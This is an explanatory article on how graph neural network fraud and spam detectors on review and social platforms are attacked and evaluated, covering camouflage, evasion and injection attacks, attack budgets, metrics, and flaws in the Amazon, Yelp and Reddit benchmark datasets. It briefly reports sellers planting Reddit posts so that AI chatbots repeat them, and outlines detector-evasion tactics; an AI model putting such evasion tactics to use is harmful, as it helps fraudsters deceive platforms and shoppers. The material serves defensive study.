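# Adversarial robustness of graph neural network fraud and spam detectors on review and social platforms

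## How a platform graph feeds a fraud detector, and why fraudsters tamper with it

Online platforms that carry reviews, posts or payments use automated detectors to find fake accounts, paid reviews and spam. Some use a graph neural network (GNN), a machine-learning model that classifies an item from its own description and those of the items connected to it. The Chinese payment service Alipay had deployed one by 2018, and Amazon lists deep graph neural networks among its tools in *Behind the scenes*, its public account of how it polices reviews. Adversarial robustness is how well a detector keeps working when somebody deliberately alters its input. Such tampering is an acute problem in fraud detection because the people under suspicion create much of the input.

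### From records to a graph

A platform stores events, such as an account reviewing a product at a certain minute from a certain device. To turn these events into a graph, an engineer decides what counts as a node and what links two nodes. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) define a node as whatever the platform has to judge, such as a review on a review site or a transaction in a trading system. Each node has a label, 0 for benign and 1 for suspicious, though people have checked only some of the labels. A relation is a rule for drawing links, such as linking two reviews by the same user or two accounts that share an IP address. The same pair of nodes can be linked under more than one relation.

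Other common constructions include transaction graphs, where payments link accounts; review graphs, where users link to the items they reviewed; and device-sharing graphs, where accounts link through common hardware (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). Most detectors in this field treat these relations separately because they differ as evidence. For example, a shared device is stronger evidence of collusion than a single payment.

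Each node also carries features, which are numbers that describe it. A review's features might be its length, its star rating and some statistics of its wording. An account's features might describe the timing of its activity. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the paper on Alipay's system, describes each account by 24 numbers, the count of its actions in each hour of the day.

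The same paper shows that the way the graph is built matters. Its first design took sign-in records of the form "account i used device j" and linked any two accounts that had used the same device within a time window. That graph is easy to work with, but it doesn't record which device the accounts shared or what type it was, so the final system kept phones, SIM cards and other identifiers as separate nodes. Projection, which links accounts directly through what they share, also lets one action create many links, and this matters for attacks. If a relation links all accounts that reviewed the same product, and 200 accounts have done so, one more review from another account creates 200 links.

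### One account, one layer, one score

A GNN works in layers. In each layer it gathers the current descriptions of a node's neighbours, condenses them, and mixes the result into the node's own description. Dou and colleagues write the step, for a graph with several relations, in a form close to this:

$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\mathbf{h}_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\big(\{\mathbf{h}_u^{(l-1)} : (v,u)\in\mathcal{E}_r\}_{r=1}^{R}\big)\Big)$$

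Here $v$ is the node to be scored and $u$ stands for any of its neighbours. The vector $\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)}$ is the description of $v$ after layer $l$, and $\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}$ is simply its list of features. $\mathcal{E}_r$ is the set of links under relation $r$, and there are $R$ relations. AGG is the aggregation, the step that combines the neighbours' descriptions by mean, sum, maximum or learned weights. The sign $\oplus$ joins the result to the node's own description, by adding the two or by placing them side by side, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After the last layer $L$ the fraud score is

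$$s_v = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_v^{(L)} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number $z$ into the range from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, each account has two features: the share of its activity that falls in its busiest hour, and the share of its reviews that give five stars. Account A has (0.3, 0.6), which looks ordinary. Under the relation "reviewed the same product", it has three neighbours with features (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.6). Their mean, (0.2, 0.6), also looks ordinary. Under "signed in on the same device", it has two neighbours with features (0.9, 1.0) and (0.7, 1.0). Their mean is (0.8, 1.0), so on average 80% of their activity falls in their busiest hour, and all their reviews give five stars.

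Suppose training has given shared products a weight of 0.5 and shared devices a weight of 2, that $\oplus$ is addition, and that $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. A's new description is then (0.3 + 0.1 + 1.6, 0.6 + 0.3 + 2.0), or (2.0, 2.9). With $\mathbf{w}$ = (2, 1) and $b$ = −5, the sum inside the sigmoid is 4.0 + 2.9 − 5 = 1.9, and the score is 0.87. Removing the two device links, without changing anything about A itself, lowers the sum to −3.3 and the score to 0.04.

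A second layer would add information from the neighbours of A's neighbours, and each further layer would reach one step further out. The detector uses the same weights for every node and ignores the order of the neighbours, so once trained it can score an account that did not exist during training. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels people have supplied. Bahi notes that because fraud is rare, an uncorrected model learns to classify everything as legitimate, and a standard remedy is to penalise each missed fraud much more than each false alarm.

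### Why fraud shows up in the links

Liu and colleagues built the Alipay system around two constraints on attackers. Devices cost money, so a group that controls many accounts will sign in to them from few devices, a pattern the paper calls device aggregation. Campaigns have deadlines, so those accounts also tend to be active at the same time, which it calls activity aggregation. Either pattern can be clear across twenty accounts even when it is faint in each one.

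The Alipay team first looked for the traces without a neural network. They linked accounts that shared devices, removed the links between accounts whose hourly activity did not match, and scored each account by the size of its remaining cluster. This caught the largest gangs accurately but did much worse on malicious accounts in small clusters. Innocent people also share addresses, for instance through a common proxy, and end up in the same clusters as criminals. The GNN replaced the fixed rule with a learned one. It summed over neighbours within each device type, so that group size still counted, and learned how much weight to give each type. The team reported that the deployed system detected tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day.

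There is also a security argument for using neighbours, although much of what follows points the other way. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that Facebook had by then run for more than two years. The team had not yet got a GNN to work on a graph of that size, so the detector applied the same idea by computing more than 20,000 features per account from the account's direct and indirect neighbours. An attacker can control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many all of its friends send. Adding honest friends as cover is difficult at scale and leaves a trail of rejected requests. The team estimated that the system cut abusive accounts on the network by 27% beyond what other methods caught, and saw no sign during the evaluation that attackers had adapted to it.

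That probably doesn't carry over fully to reviews and posts. A Facebook friendship needs the other person's consent, while an account that reviews a popular product becomes linked to every other reviewer of it without anyone's consent. The Facebook paper also leaves the case of abusive accounts that befriend one another for separate discussion.

### Why these graphs attract tampering

Influence on these platforms is worth money. Amazon describes brokers who recruit reviewers with cash or free products, and reports that it stopped more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. A newer motive on Reddit is to influence what AI chatbots say. Moderators of a biohacking forum told Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were planting posts there so that chatbots would repeat them. Such posts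 can make money for the seller even if no one on Reddit clicks a link.

Fake accounts are also cheap to open. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past the text-message check at sign-up. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives an average price of 12 US cents for Amazon and 10 cents for X. Prices depend heavily on the country of the phone number, from 8 cents for Russia and 26 cents for the United States to almost five dollars for Japan. The price covers an attempt, which may fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

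A twelve-cent account is empty, so it isn't very convincing. In Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Reddit moderators describe "warmed up" profiles with posting histories like anyone else's, and real people whom companies pay to join in. These are more convincing but cost more, and there is no public evidence of how much more.

Platforms could make it harder to participate, but they are useful because they are open. Amazon accepts reviews from people who bought the product somewhere else and reserves a "Verified Purchase" badge for its own customers. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit requires accounts that look suspiciously automated to prove they are human and otherwise relies on detection. The company said it catches about 25,000 posts and comments and close to two million inauthentic votes a day.

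A fraudster who posts a review adds a node, its features and its links to the detector's input. Bahi argues that GNNs are vulnerable to a few added or removed links in any application, and that in fraud detection the adversary has both the incentive and the means to make those changes. The fraudster controls only part of the input, however. Amazon's models also use sign-in activity and ties between accounts, which a reviewer can influence but cannot see as the platform does.

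### Camouflage

Dou and colleagues named two ways in which fraudsters blend in. In feature camouflage, fraudsters make their text, timing or profile resemble that of honest users. Their examples include breaking up telltale words with special characters and posting fake reviews written by a language model. In relation camouflage, fraudsters link mostly to honest users, which they can do by posting ordinary reviews or connecting to reputable accounts. In the worked example above, account A would try to outnumber its two bad neighbours with honest ones. Graph researchers call a graph homophilous if linked nodes mostly share a label and heterophilous if they mostly do not, so relation camouflage makes the fraudster's surroundings more heterophilous.

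Two newer papers suggest that feature camouflage is heavier on real platforms than in standard test data. *Grad* (2025) reports 83.2% similarity between fraudsters and benign users in real-world cases, against 41.8% in the widely used Amazon dataset. *CAMERA* (2026), which tests a detector on text from Reddit, Instagram, Amazon and Yelp, argues that real fraud is harder to find than the anomalies in constructed benchmarks because of "semantic camouflage", malicious intent hidden under innocuous wording. Both papers introduce detectors meant for heavy camouflage, which creates an incentive to stress it. Their claim is still plausible, because a dataset can only label fraud that somebody caught.

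### The vocabulary of attacks

The term "camouflage" describes what fraudsters do, but security researchers describe attacks by what the attacker can change, when, and what the attacker knows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual terms.

Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph on which a trained detector makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the detector learns to make errors. The distinction is clear in experiments but less so on platforms, because many graph detectors train on a graph that already contains the unlabelled nodes they will later score. A company that retrains on recent records may also treat fraud that evaded detection as an example of honest behaviour.

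A modification attack changes what is already in the graph, either its links and nodes (a structural perturbation) or the numbers that describe a node (a feature perturbation). A graph injection attack adds new nodes with their own features and links and leaves existing ones unchanged. Dai and colleagues consider injection more practical because opening new accounts is easy, while changing other people's records requires breaking into servers or accounts. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, make the same case and define the attack formally. The attacker tries to make the detector recognise as few nodes as possible in a given set of fraud nodes. To do this, the attacker may add at most $\Delta$ nodes and $\eta$ links, and every new link must touch at least one new node.

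The last condition is unrealistically strict. A fraudster with an existing account can review another product or delete an old review without special access. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, therefore let each fraudulent node add and remove its own links. These changes formally count as a modification attack, and they take little effort.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the detector's parameters, the graph and the labels. Hardly any fraudster has this access, but researchers use the setting to study the worst case. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but may have some or all of the graph, some labels, or the ability to query the detector. The usual black-box method is to train a substitute for the detector, called a surrogate model, and design the attack against that. The attack often works on the real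 detector too, though less well when the two models have very different designs. Even a black-box setting can assume more knowledge than a real attacker would have. Choi and colleagues give their attacker the original graph and part of the labels. An outsider can reconstruct who reviewed what on a public site, but not who shares a device.

Finally, every attack has a budget, the limit on how many nodes, links or feature values it may change. Without one the question is trivial, since an attacker who may rewrite the whole graph can produce any score. The simplest budgets count changes. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim object that changes differ in price: a review of a popular product is almost free, and reusing an aged account is costly. They give each relation $r$ a unit cost $c_r^{+}$ for adding a link and $c_r^{-}$ for removing one, and require

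$$\sum_r \left(c_r^{+} b_r + c_r^{-} k_r\right) \le B$$

where $b_r$ and $k_r$ are the numbers of links added and removed and $B$ is the total budget. If a shared-product link costs 1 and a shared-device link costs 5, a budget of 10 buys ten of the former or two of the latter. They also run a version in which the attacker changes one record, such as which user a review belongs to, and all the links that depend on it change together. That is closer to how a platform's graph behaves. The prices are scenarios, as the authors say themselves; nobody has yet measured them from operational data.

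### Measuring a detector, and the damage to it

Because fraud is rare, the most familiar measure, accuracy, is misleading. If 5 of 100 accounts are fraudulent, a detector that labels every account honest is 95% accurate but catches no fraudsters.

A useful detector might rank the 100 accounts by fraud score and place the five fraudsters at positions 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. If the platform flags the top ten accounts, recall, the share of fraudsters that the detector catches, is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent, is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Accuracy is 93%, lower than that of the detector that does nothing.

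Two further metrics measure the quality of the whole ranking without a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of fraud–honest pairs in which the fraudster has the higher score. With 5 fraudsters and 95 honest accounts, there are 475 pairs. The fraudsters have 0, 0, 2, 6 and 15 honest accounts above them, so 23 pairs are in the wrong order and AUROC is 452/475, or 0.95. Random ranking would give 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is usually calculated as the average of the precision at each fraudster's position. Here that is the mean of 1/1, 2/2, 3/5, 4/10 and 5/20, or 0.65. Random ranking would give about 0.05, the share of accounts that are fraudulent.

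Suppose an attacker now protects the accounts at positions 2 and 5 by lowering their scores until 20 and 30 honest accounts, respectively, rank above them. No other score changes, and the platform keeps its cut-off.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 91% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Misclassification rate, two targeted accounts | 0% | 100% |

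All five rows describe the same event. The misclassification rate, which is the share of targeted fraud nodes that the detector labels benign, has risen from 0% to 100%, while AUROC is still fairly high and accuracy has barely changed.

AUROC also hides how much harder it is to find fraudsters among more honest accounts. If 855 more honest accounts join the first 95, with the same spread of scores, each fraudster in the ranking from before the attack has ten times as many honest accounts above it. AUROC stays at 0.95 because the share of correctly ordered pairs is the same, but AUPRC falls from 0.65 to about 0.45. Anyone working down the list now has to review 155 accounts to reach the fifth fraudster, up from 20. Bahi points out that analysts can review only so many alerts, and Xu and colleagues note that when abusive accounts are rare, a small loss of precision means action against a large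 number of innocent users.

Misclassification rates from different studies also need careful comparison, because each rate depends on which nodes the attacker picked. A rate over only the fraudsters the detector caught before the attack measures something different from a rate over all fraudsters, including those it already missed. In the example, the rate over all five fraudsters rises from 20% to 60%.

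## What the Amazon, Yelp and Reddit datasets contain

Most published tests of these detectors, and of attacks on them, use three public datasets built from Amazon, Yelp and Reddit. Platforms rarely publish lists of confirmed fraudsters, so researchers based the labels on other shoppers' votes on Amazon, the results of Yelp's own review filter, and account bans on Reddit. A detector's score on one of these datasets measures how well it reproduces those labels, which may not closely match actual fraud.

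Dou and colleagues built the Amazon and Yelp graphs. The table uses the version of the Reddit dataset described in *Truncated Affinity Maximization* (Qiao and Pang, 2023), a paper on finding unusual nodes without labels.

| | Amazon | Yelp | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A node is | a user who reviewed musical instruments | a review of a hotel or restaurant | a user, and probably also a forum |
| Nodes | 11,944 | 45,954 | 10,984 |
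| Share labelled as fraud | 6.9% or 9.5% | 14.5% | 3.3% |
| Features per node | 25 | 32 | 64 |
| Relations | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Links, relations merged | 4,398,392 | 3,846,979 | 168,016 |
| Source of the label | readers' votes | Yelp's filter | bans |

Two better-known graphs are also called Amazon and Reddit. In general GNN research, "Amazon" usually means a co-purchase graph, in which nodes are products, links connect products that customers often buy together, and labels are product categories. "Reddit" usually means a graph of posts, in which links connect posts that the same person commented on and labels are subreddits (topic forums). Neither graph has fraud labels. An attack that makes a model put a camera in the wrong category is evidence about GNNs in general, but the Amazon co-purchase graph doesn't include anyone trying to avoid detection.

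### Amazon: reviewers whom readers found unhelpful

The Amazon reviews come from a collection that McAuley and Leskovec published in 2013, when shoppers could mark a review as helpful or unhelpful. Dou and colleagues label a user benign if more than 80% of the votes on that user's reviews are "helpful", and fraudulent if fewer than 20% are.

Dou and colleagues adapted this rule from *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to Amazon's film and television reviews. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-offs at 70% and 30% and considered only users with at least 20 votes. Dou and colleagues moved the cut-offs further apart but don't mention a minimum number of votes. Without a minimum, a reviewer whose only vote is "unhelpful" would be labelled a fraudster.

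Even with many votes, the label records only what readers thought of the writing. An honest review can be short, grumpy or badly spelled, and a paid review by a competent writer can collect helpful votes. Fraudsters who work in groups can also vote for one another. Dou and colleagues do not check the label against confirmed fraud. The rule also leaves out everybody between the two cut-offs, so the detector never has to classify users on whom readers disagreed.

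Three relations link the users. The first links users who reviewed the same product. The second links users who gave the same star rating within a week of each other, even if they reviewed different products. The third links the 5% of user pairs whose review text is most similar.

The published link counts for the rating and text relations look swapped. The text rule should link 5% of the roughly 71.3 million possible pairs among 11,944 users, or 3,566,180 pairs. Dou and colleagues list 1,036,737 links for the text relation and 3,566,479 for the rating relation, which is within 300 of the count expected for text. A swap would matter little for a detector that merges all relations, but more for an attack study that weights changes to each relation separately, since the study may count text changes as rating changes.

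### Whether Amazon's features give away the label

The 25 features also come from Zhang and colleagues, whose list includes username length, the spread of star ratings, the days between a user's first and last review, and the sentiment of the text. Counted item by item, the list has about 36 entries, 12 of which describe the helpful and unhelpful votes a user received (totals, ratios, means, medians, minima and maxima). Dou and colleagues kept 25 features without naming them, so it is unclear from their paper whether the votes that define the label are also in the input. Only about 24 entries don't involve votes, so at least one vote feature may have been kept, but a slightly different way of counting would remove this evidence.

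If the ratio of helpful votes is among the 25 features, the label is a threshold on one column. A detector could ignore the graph, rank users by that column and reach an AUROC of 1. Tests of link attacks would then understate the danger, because changing links doesn't alter that column. The results of feature attacks would depend mostly on whether the attacker may edit it. High scores would also be weak evidence of performance in live use, where a platform wants to judge a reviewer before readers have voted.

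There is some evidence against this extreme case. CARE-GNN, the detector Dou and colleagues propose, includes a small single-layer component that scores each user from that user's own features. If the exact ratio were among those features, this component could in principle rank the labelled users perfectly. On Amazon it did about as well as the full detector, whose AUROC was about 0.90, so either the features don't include the exact ratio or training failed to single it out.

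The features may still partly leak the label, because a user with many unhelpful votes and few helpful ones probably falls below the 20% threshold. Dou and colleagues concluded that Amazon's features are informative enough to identify the fraudsters, whereas on Yelp the graph improved on the features. With or without a leak, an attack on the links can do less damage on Amazon than on Yelp. The data file is public, so testing each of the 25 feature columns against the label would show whether there is a leak.

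### Why papers disagree about the share of fraud

Papers that use the same Amazon labels report the share of fraudsters as 9.5%, 6.87% or 6.66%. Dou and colleagues give 9.5% alongside a total of 11,944 users, while Qiao and Pang count 821 fraudsters among 11,944 users, which is 6.87%. Both can be right if 9.5% refers only to labelled users, because 821 is 9.5% of about 8,640. The remaining 3,300 or so users would then be unlabelled, presumably because they had no votes or fell between the cut-offs, and dividing by 11,944 would count them as honest.

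The 6.66% belongs to a smaller graph. For their main experiments Qiao and Pang used only the same-product relation and removed every user without a link, which left 693 fraudsters among 10,244 users. (That division gives 6.8%, so the printed percentage is slightly off.)

The same step changes Yelp far more. Qiao and Pang kept only the relation that joins reviews by the same user, and the share of fraud fell from 14.5% to 4.9%. Papers may call either version Yelp, but a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.15 on the original and 0.05 on the reduced version. An AUPRC of 0.15 is therefore no better than chance on the original but three times the chance level on the reduced version.

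### Yelp: reviews that Yelp's filter rejected

Yelp runs an automatic filter that recommends some reviews and sets others aside. Dou and colleagues label the recommended reviews legitimate and the rest spam. They took the reviews and their 32 features from a 2015 study by Rayana and Akoglu.

Yelp's filter labels are closer to fraud than helpfulness votes are, because Yelp designed the filter to find unreliable reviews and can use data that outsiders never see. But the labels are still the output of another detector, so a GNN that scores well on them has learned to agree with the filter, including where the filter is wrong. Fake reviews that the filter missed, which are the best disguised, count as honest in both training and testing. Attack studies on this dataset target reviews that Yelp had already caught, so they start from fraudsters who had failed to evade the filter.

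The relations may also overlap with the signals the filter uses. The three relations connect reviews by the same user, reviews of the same product with the same star rating, and reviews of the same product from the same month. Dou and colleagues chose them because earlier studies had found that opinion spammers are connected through users, products, text and time. If the filter uses the same signals, some of the graph's predictive value comes from how the labels were made.

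Qiao and Pang removed reviews with no same-user link, which left 1,217 of the 6,674 rejected reviews. So 82% of the rejected reviews came from accounts with no other review in the dataset, compared with about 40% of the recommended reviews. A typical spam review on Yelp therefore has no neighbours under the same-user relation, which looks like the most informative one. The detector must rely on other reviews of the same hotel or restaurant, most of them by unrelated users.

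Other papers use the name Yelp for different graphs. Zhang and colleagues classify 32,393 users and count anyone with at least one fake review as a fraudster, which makes 30% of the users fraudulent. Guo, Weng and colleagues (2026) test *L2IR*, a detector that adds a language model's analysis of each account, on a graph of 12,024 reviewers of New York restaurants. That graph has four relations, and 12% of its reviewers are fraudulent. Scores on these graphs are not comparable with scores on the graph of 45,954 reviews.

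The Amazon and Yelp reviews date from 2015 or earlier, so neither dataset contains fake reviews written by a modern language model.

### Reddit: users who were banned

Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec (2019) originally collected the Reddit data for *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks*, to predict which subreddit a user would post in next. They took one month of public posts and kept the 1,000 most active subreddits and the 10,000 most active users, which gave 672,447 posts. They turned each post into numbers with LIWC, a tool that counts words in psychological and linguistic categories. They also tried to predict bans, for which they marked the last post of each of 366 banned users.

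Later researchers dropped the order of events and turned the data into a fixed graph of 10,984 nodes, of which the 366 banned users are the positives. Qiao and Pang call this graph a network of forum posts, but Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, describe all the nodes as users, linked if they take part in the same subreddits. They also add nine measures of graph position to the 64 text features.

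Neither description fits the source well. Kumar and colleagues selected only 10,000 users, so the other 984 nodes must be something else, most likely subreddits. The links probably run from users to the subreddits where they posted. If they instead joined users who shared a subreddit, a single subreddit with 600 of these users would produce nearly 180,000 links, more than the 168,016 in the whole graph.

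If so, two things follow for anyone who reads a score on this dataset. A banned user's neighbours are all subreddits, and a subreddit cannot carry the "banned" label. The share of banned neighbours is then zero by construction and shows nothing about disguise. The subreddits also pad the honest class. Suppose a detector can tell forums from people but ranks the people at random. It places all 984 forums below every banned user and gets half of the other pairs right, so its AUROC is

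$$\frac{984 + 0.5 \times 9{,}634}{10{,}618} \approx 0.55$$

Reported scores are often not much higher. Kumar and colleagues reached 0.599 when they predicted bans from the sequence of posts, while the same method reached 0.831 on Wikipedia. Qiao and Pang compared eight unsupervised methods on the fixed graph, and none scored above 0.61.

The bans may explain some of the difficulty. Kumar and colleagues give no reasons for them, and Reddit bans people for harassment and many other offences besides spam. A user banned for abuse need not resemble a spammer. The selection also favours busy accounts, so a throwaway account that posts one advertisement and disappears is unlikely to be in the data. An honest label means only that the data contain no ban for that user in that month.

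### How camouflaged the fraudsters are

Dou and colleagues presented the Amazon and Yelp graphs as evidence that fraudsters disguise themselves. To measure relation camouflage, they looked at how often linked nodes share a label. For a fraud node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$, the quantity of interest is

$$c(v) = \frac{|\{u \in N(v) : y_u = 1\}|}{|N(v)|}$$

where $y_u = 1$ means that neighbour $u$ is also labelled fraudulent. The average over all fraud nodes is the share of same-label neighbours, and Dou and colleagues read a low average as successful camouflage.

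The table of averages in the 2020 CARE-GNN paper is wrong. In June 2021, Dou (2020) posted a correction in *CARE-GNN*, the paper's code and data repository, with new values for fraud nodes only. The values for the two Yelp relations based on shared products rose from 0.05 each to 0.176 and 0.186, so the paper's table makes the camouflage look more than three times as heavy as it was. The value for the same-user relation barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.909.

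The next table compares the corrected values, and those Guo and colleagues measured on their own Yelp graph, with the share of fraud in each graph. The last column gives their ratio. Random linking would give a ratio of 1 on average if fraudsters and honest users had equally many links.

| Graph and relation | Fraud among fraudsters' neighbours | Fraud in the graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews: same user | 90.9% | 14.5% | 6.3 |
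| Yelp reviews: same product and month | 17.6% | 14.5% | 1.2 |
| Yelp reviews: same product and rating | 18.6% | 14.5% | 1.3 |
| Yelp reviews: merged | 18.4% | 14.5% | 1.3 |
| Amazon: same product | 16.7% | 6.9% | 2.4 |
| Amazon: same rating within a week | 5.6% | 6.9% | 0.8 |
| Amazon: similar text | 5.3% | 6.9% | 0.8 |
| Amazon: merged | 7.2% | 6.9% | 1.0 |
| Yelp users: same product, close in order | 9.8% | 12.0% | 0.8 |
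| Yelp users: same extreme rating in a month | 6.7% | 12.0% | 0.6 |
| Yelp users: similar text | 15.5% | 12.0% | 1.3 |
| Yelp users: active on the same day | 7.0% | 12.0% | 0.6 |
| Yelp users: merged | 9.6% | 12.0% | 0.8 |

Guo and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in Amazon, with 16.7% for shared products, 5.1% for ratings, 6.4% for text and 7.9% for the merged graph. They conclude that both datasets contain a high degree of camouflaged fraud.

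The Amazon ratios don't support the claim that fraudsters camouflage themselves among honest users. About 93% of a fraudster's neighbours are honest, but so are about 93% of all users, so linking to people at random would produce the same share. Among users who reviewed the same product, fraudsters are linked to one another more than twice as often as chance would predict, which is the opposite of what camouflage would produce. The same is true of the Yelp reviews, where every ratio is above 1. Dou and colleagues mention the rarity of fraud as one cause of the low numbers, alongside camouflage, but their measure cannot separate the two.

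Qiao and Pang found that in most of their datasets honest nodes link largely to honest nodes, while fraudsters have few neighbours of their own kind, a pattern they named one-class homophily. The rarity of fraud can produce such a gap by itself. If links were random in a graph with 7% fraud, honest nodes would share a label with 93% of their neighbours and fraudsters with 7%. Qiao and Pang report an exception for Yelp's same-user relation, where the two groups have similar shares of same-label neighbours because an account's reviews mostly get the same verdict.

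Guo and colleagues' Yelp users are the best case for real relation camouflage. Fraudsters there meet other fraudsters only about 0.6 times as often as their numbers suggest, both among users who gave the same extreme rating and among users active on the same day. Even this has an innocent explanation. People who review a lot have more links, so they turn up more often in everyone's neighbourhood. The fairer baseline is the fraudsters' share of all link ends,

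$$\pi_d = \frac{\sum_{v:\,y_v=1} d_v}{\sum_{v} d_v}$$

where $d_v$ is the number of links of node $v$. If 12 users in 100 are fraudsters with 10 links each, and the 88 honest users have 20 links each, the fraudsters hold 120 of 1,880 link ends, or 6.4%. Random linking would then give about the 7% that Guo and colleagues observed. Neither group tabulates links separately for fraudsters and honest users, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

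The evidence for feature camouflage is weaker still. Both groups compute the similarity between a fraudster's features and those of its neighbours, where 1 means identical. The corrected averages are 0.99 on Yelp and 0.69 on Amazon, and Guo and colleagues report 0.76 for their Yelp users and 0.70 for Amazon. These averages depend heavily on how the features are scaled, since any two nodes look alike if all their features are small numbers. The much lower figure for Amazon in *Grad* comes from a different measure. Showing that fraudsters imitate honest users would also require the similarity between pairs of honest users, which neither table includes.

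The corrected Yelp figures can be compared with each other because they are scaled the same way. Feature similarity is 0.991 under the same-user relation, where nine in ten neighbours of a spam review are also spam, and 0.988 under the relations where fewer than two in ten are. Raw features therefore hardly distinguish spam neighbours from honest ones, so a detector can hardly filter out misleading neighbours by plain similarity. The spammers may have copied honest reviewers, or the 32 features may never have separated the two groups well. To find out which, researchers would need to follow the same accounts over time and see whether their features and links changed after the platform began to catch them.

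## What is observed on real platforms

Researchers can label fraud without relying on votes, filters or bans only if they observe someone committing it. A group of marketing economists did this for Amazon by monitoring the places where sellers buy reviews. For other platforms, most public evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies private Facebook groups in which sellers offer free products in return for five-star reviews. Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked products from the groups every week, without regard to type or popularity, and looked them up on Amazon. This produced a sample of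 about 1,500 products whose sellers were known to be recruiting reviewers. For comparison, the researchers chose the 2,714 competitors that appeared most often beside those products in search results.

The reviewer buys the product, posts the review, and gets the price back through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. The mean price was $33, so a bought review costs far more than an empty fake account, which costs 12 cents, although the seller recovers part of the refund as sales revenue. Sellers accepted only people in the United States with an Amazon account and a history of reviews, and they encouraged long reviews with photos.

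This is feature camouflage with hardly any forgery, because only the opinion is bought. The account belongs to a real customer, and the purchase is real and can earn the "Verified Purchase" badge. Most of the products were also established, with a median of 45 reviews when the team first saw them recruiting reviewers, so a bought review usually landed among older reviews that may well have been honest.

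In the weeks after recruiting began, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales increased from about 16 to 20 units a week. These are before-and-after comparisons, but He and colleagues also used a temporary change in Amazon's deletion policy to show that the manipulation itself raised sales. Once recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests many of the products were poor.

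Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but slowly. On the recruiting products, 43% of posted reviews eventually disappeared, against 23% on the comparison products. The median delay was 53 days, while the median campaign lasted six. The deletion rate for bought reviews alone depends on how many of the reviews sellers had bought. If $q$ is that share, $r$ is the rate at which Amazon deleted bought reviews, and it deleted the others at the comparison rate, then

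$$0.43 = q\,r + 0.23\,(1-q)$$

$r$ would be 43% if sellers had bought every review and 63% if they had bought half. Neither figure includes reviews that Amazon blocked before publication.

The deleted reviews were longer and had more photos than the ones that stayed up. Those traits normally suggest an honest reviewer, so Amazon was probably relying on something else, perhaps the links between accounts that it says its models use.

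*Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports surveys of 36 agents who recruit reviewers in the same trade and 38 people who write reviews for them. The surveys covered how respondents think detection works. Their rings have ways of evading it, so at least some of the camouflage is deliberate.

### Shared reviewers give the buyers away

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used the same products to test which kind of evidence best identifies a seller who buys reviews. They drew a graph in which each node is a product and links connect products that share reviewers. They described each product's position in the graph with four numbers and gave these to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, rather than to a GNN.

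The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a product's neighbours that are linked to each other. A product that shares reviewers with ten others has 45 such pairs, and if 30 of them are linked, its coefficient is 0.67. Eigenvector centrality was the next most useful. It is high for products whose neighbours also score highly. Products that bought reviews scored high because they draw on the same limited pool of paid reviewers, while other products draw on millions of customers.

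| Evidence given to the classifier | AUROC | Buyers caught | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

Links alone gave the highest AUROC, though metadata came close. The text-only classifier caught fewer of the products that had bought reviews but raised less than half as many false alarms. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a comparison product could have bought reviews somewhere the team wasn't monitoring.

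False alarms matter more on a real platform than in this sample, where more than a third of the products had bought reviews. At that rate, about 73% of the products flagged for sharing reviewers would have bought reviews. If only 5% of products had bought reviews, the same error rates would lower that share to about 21%.

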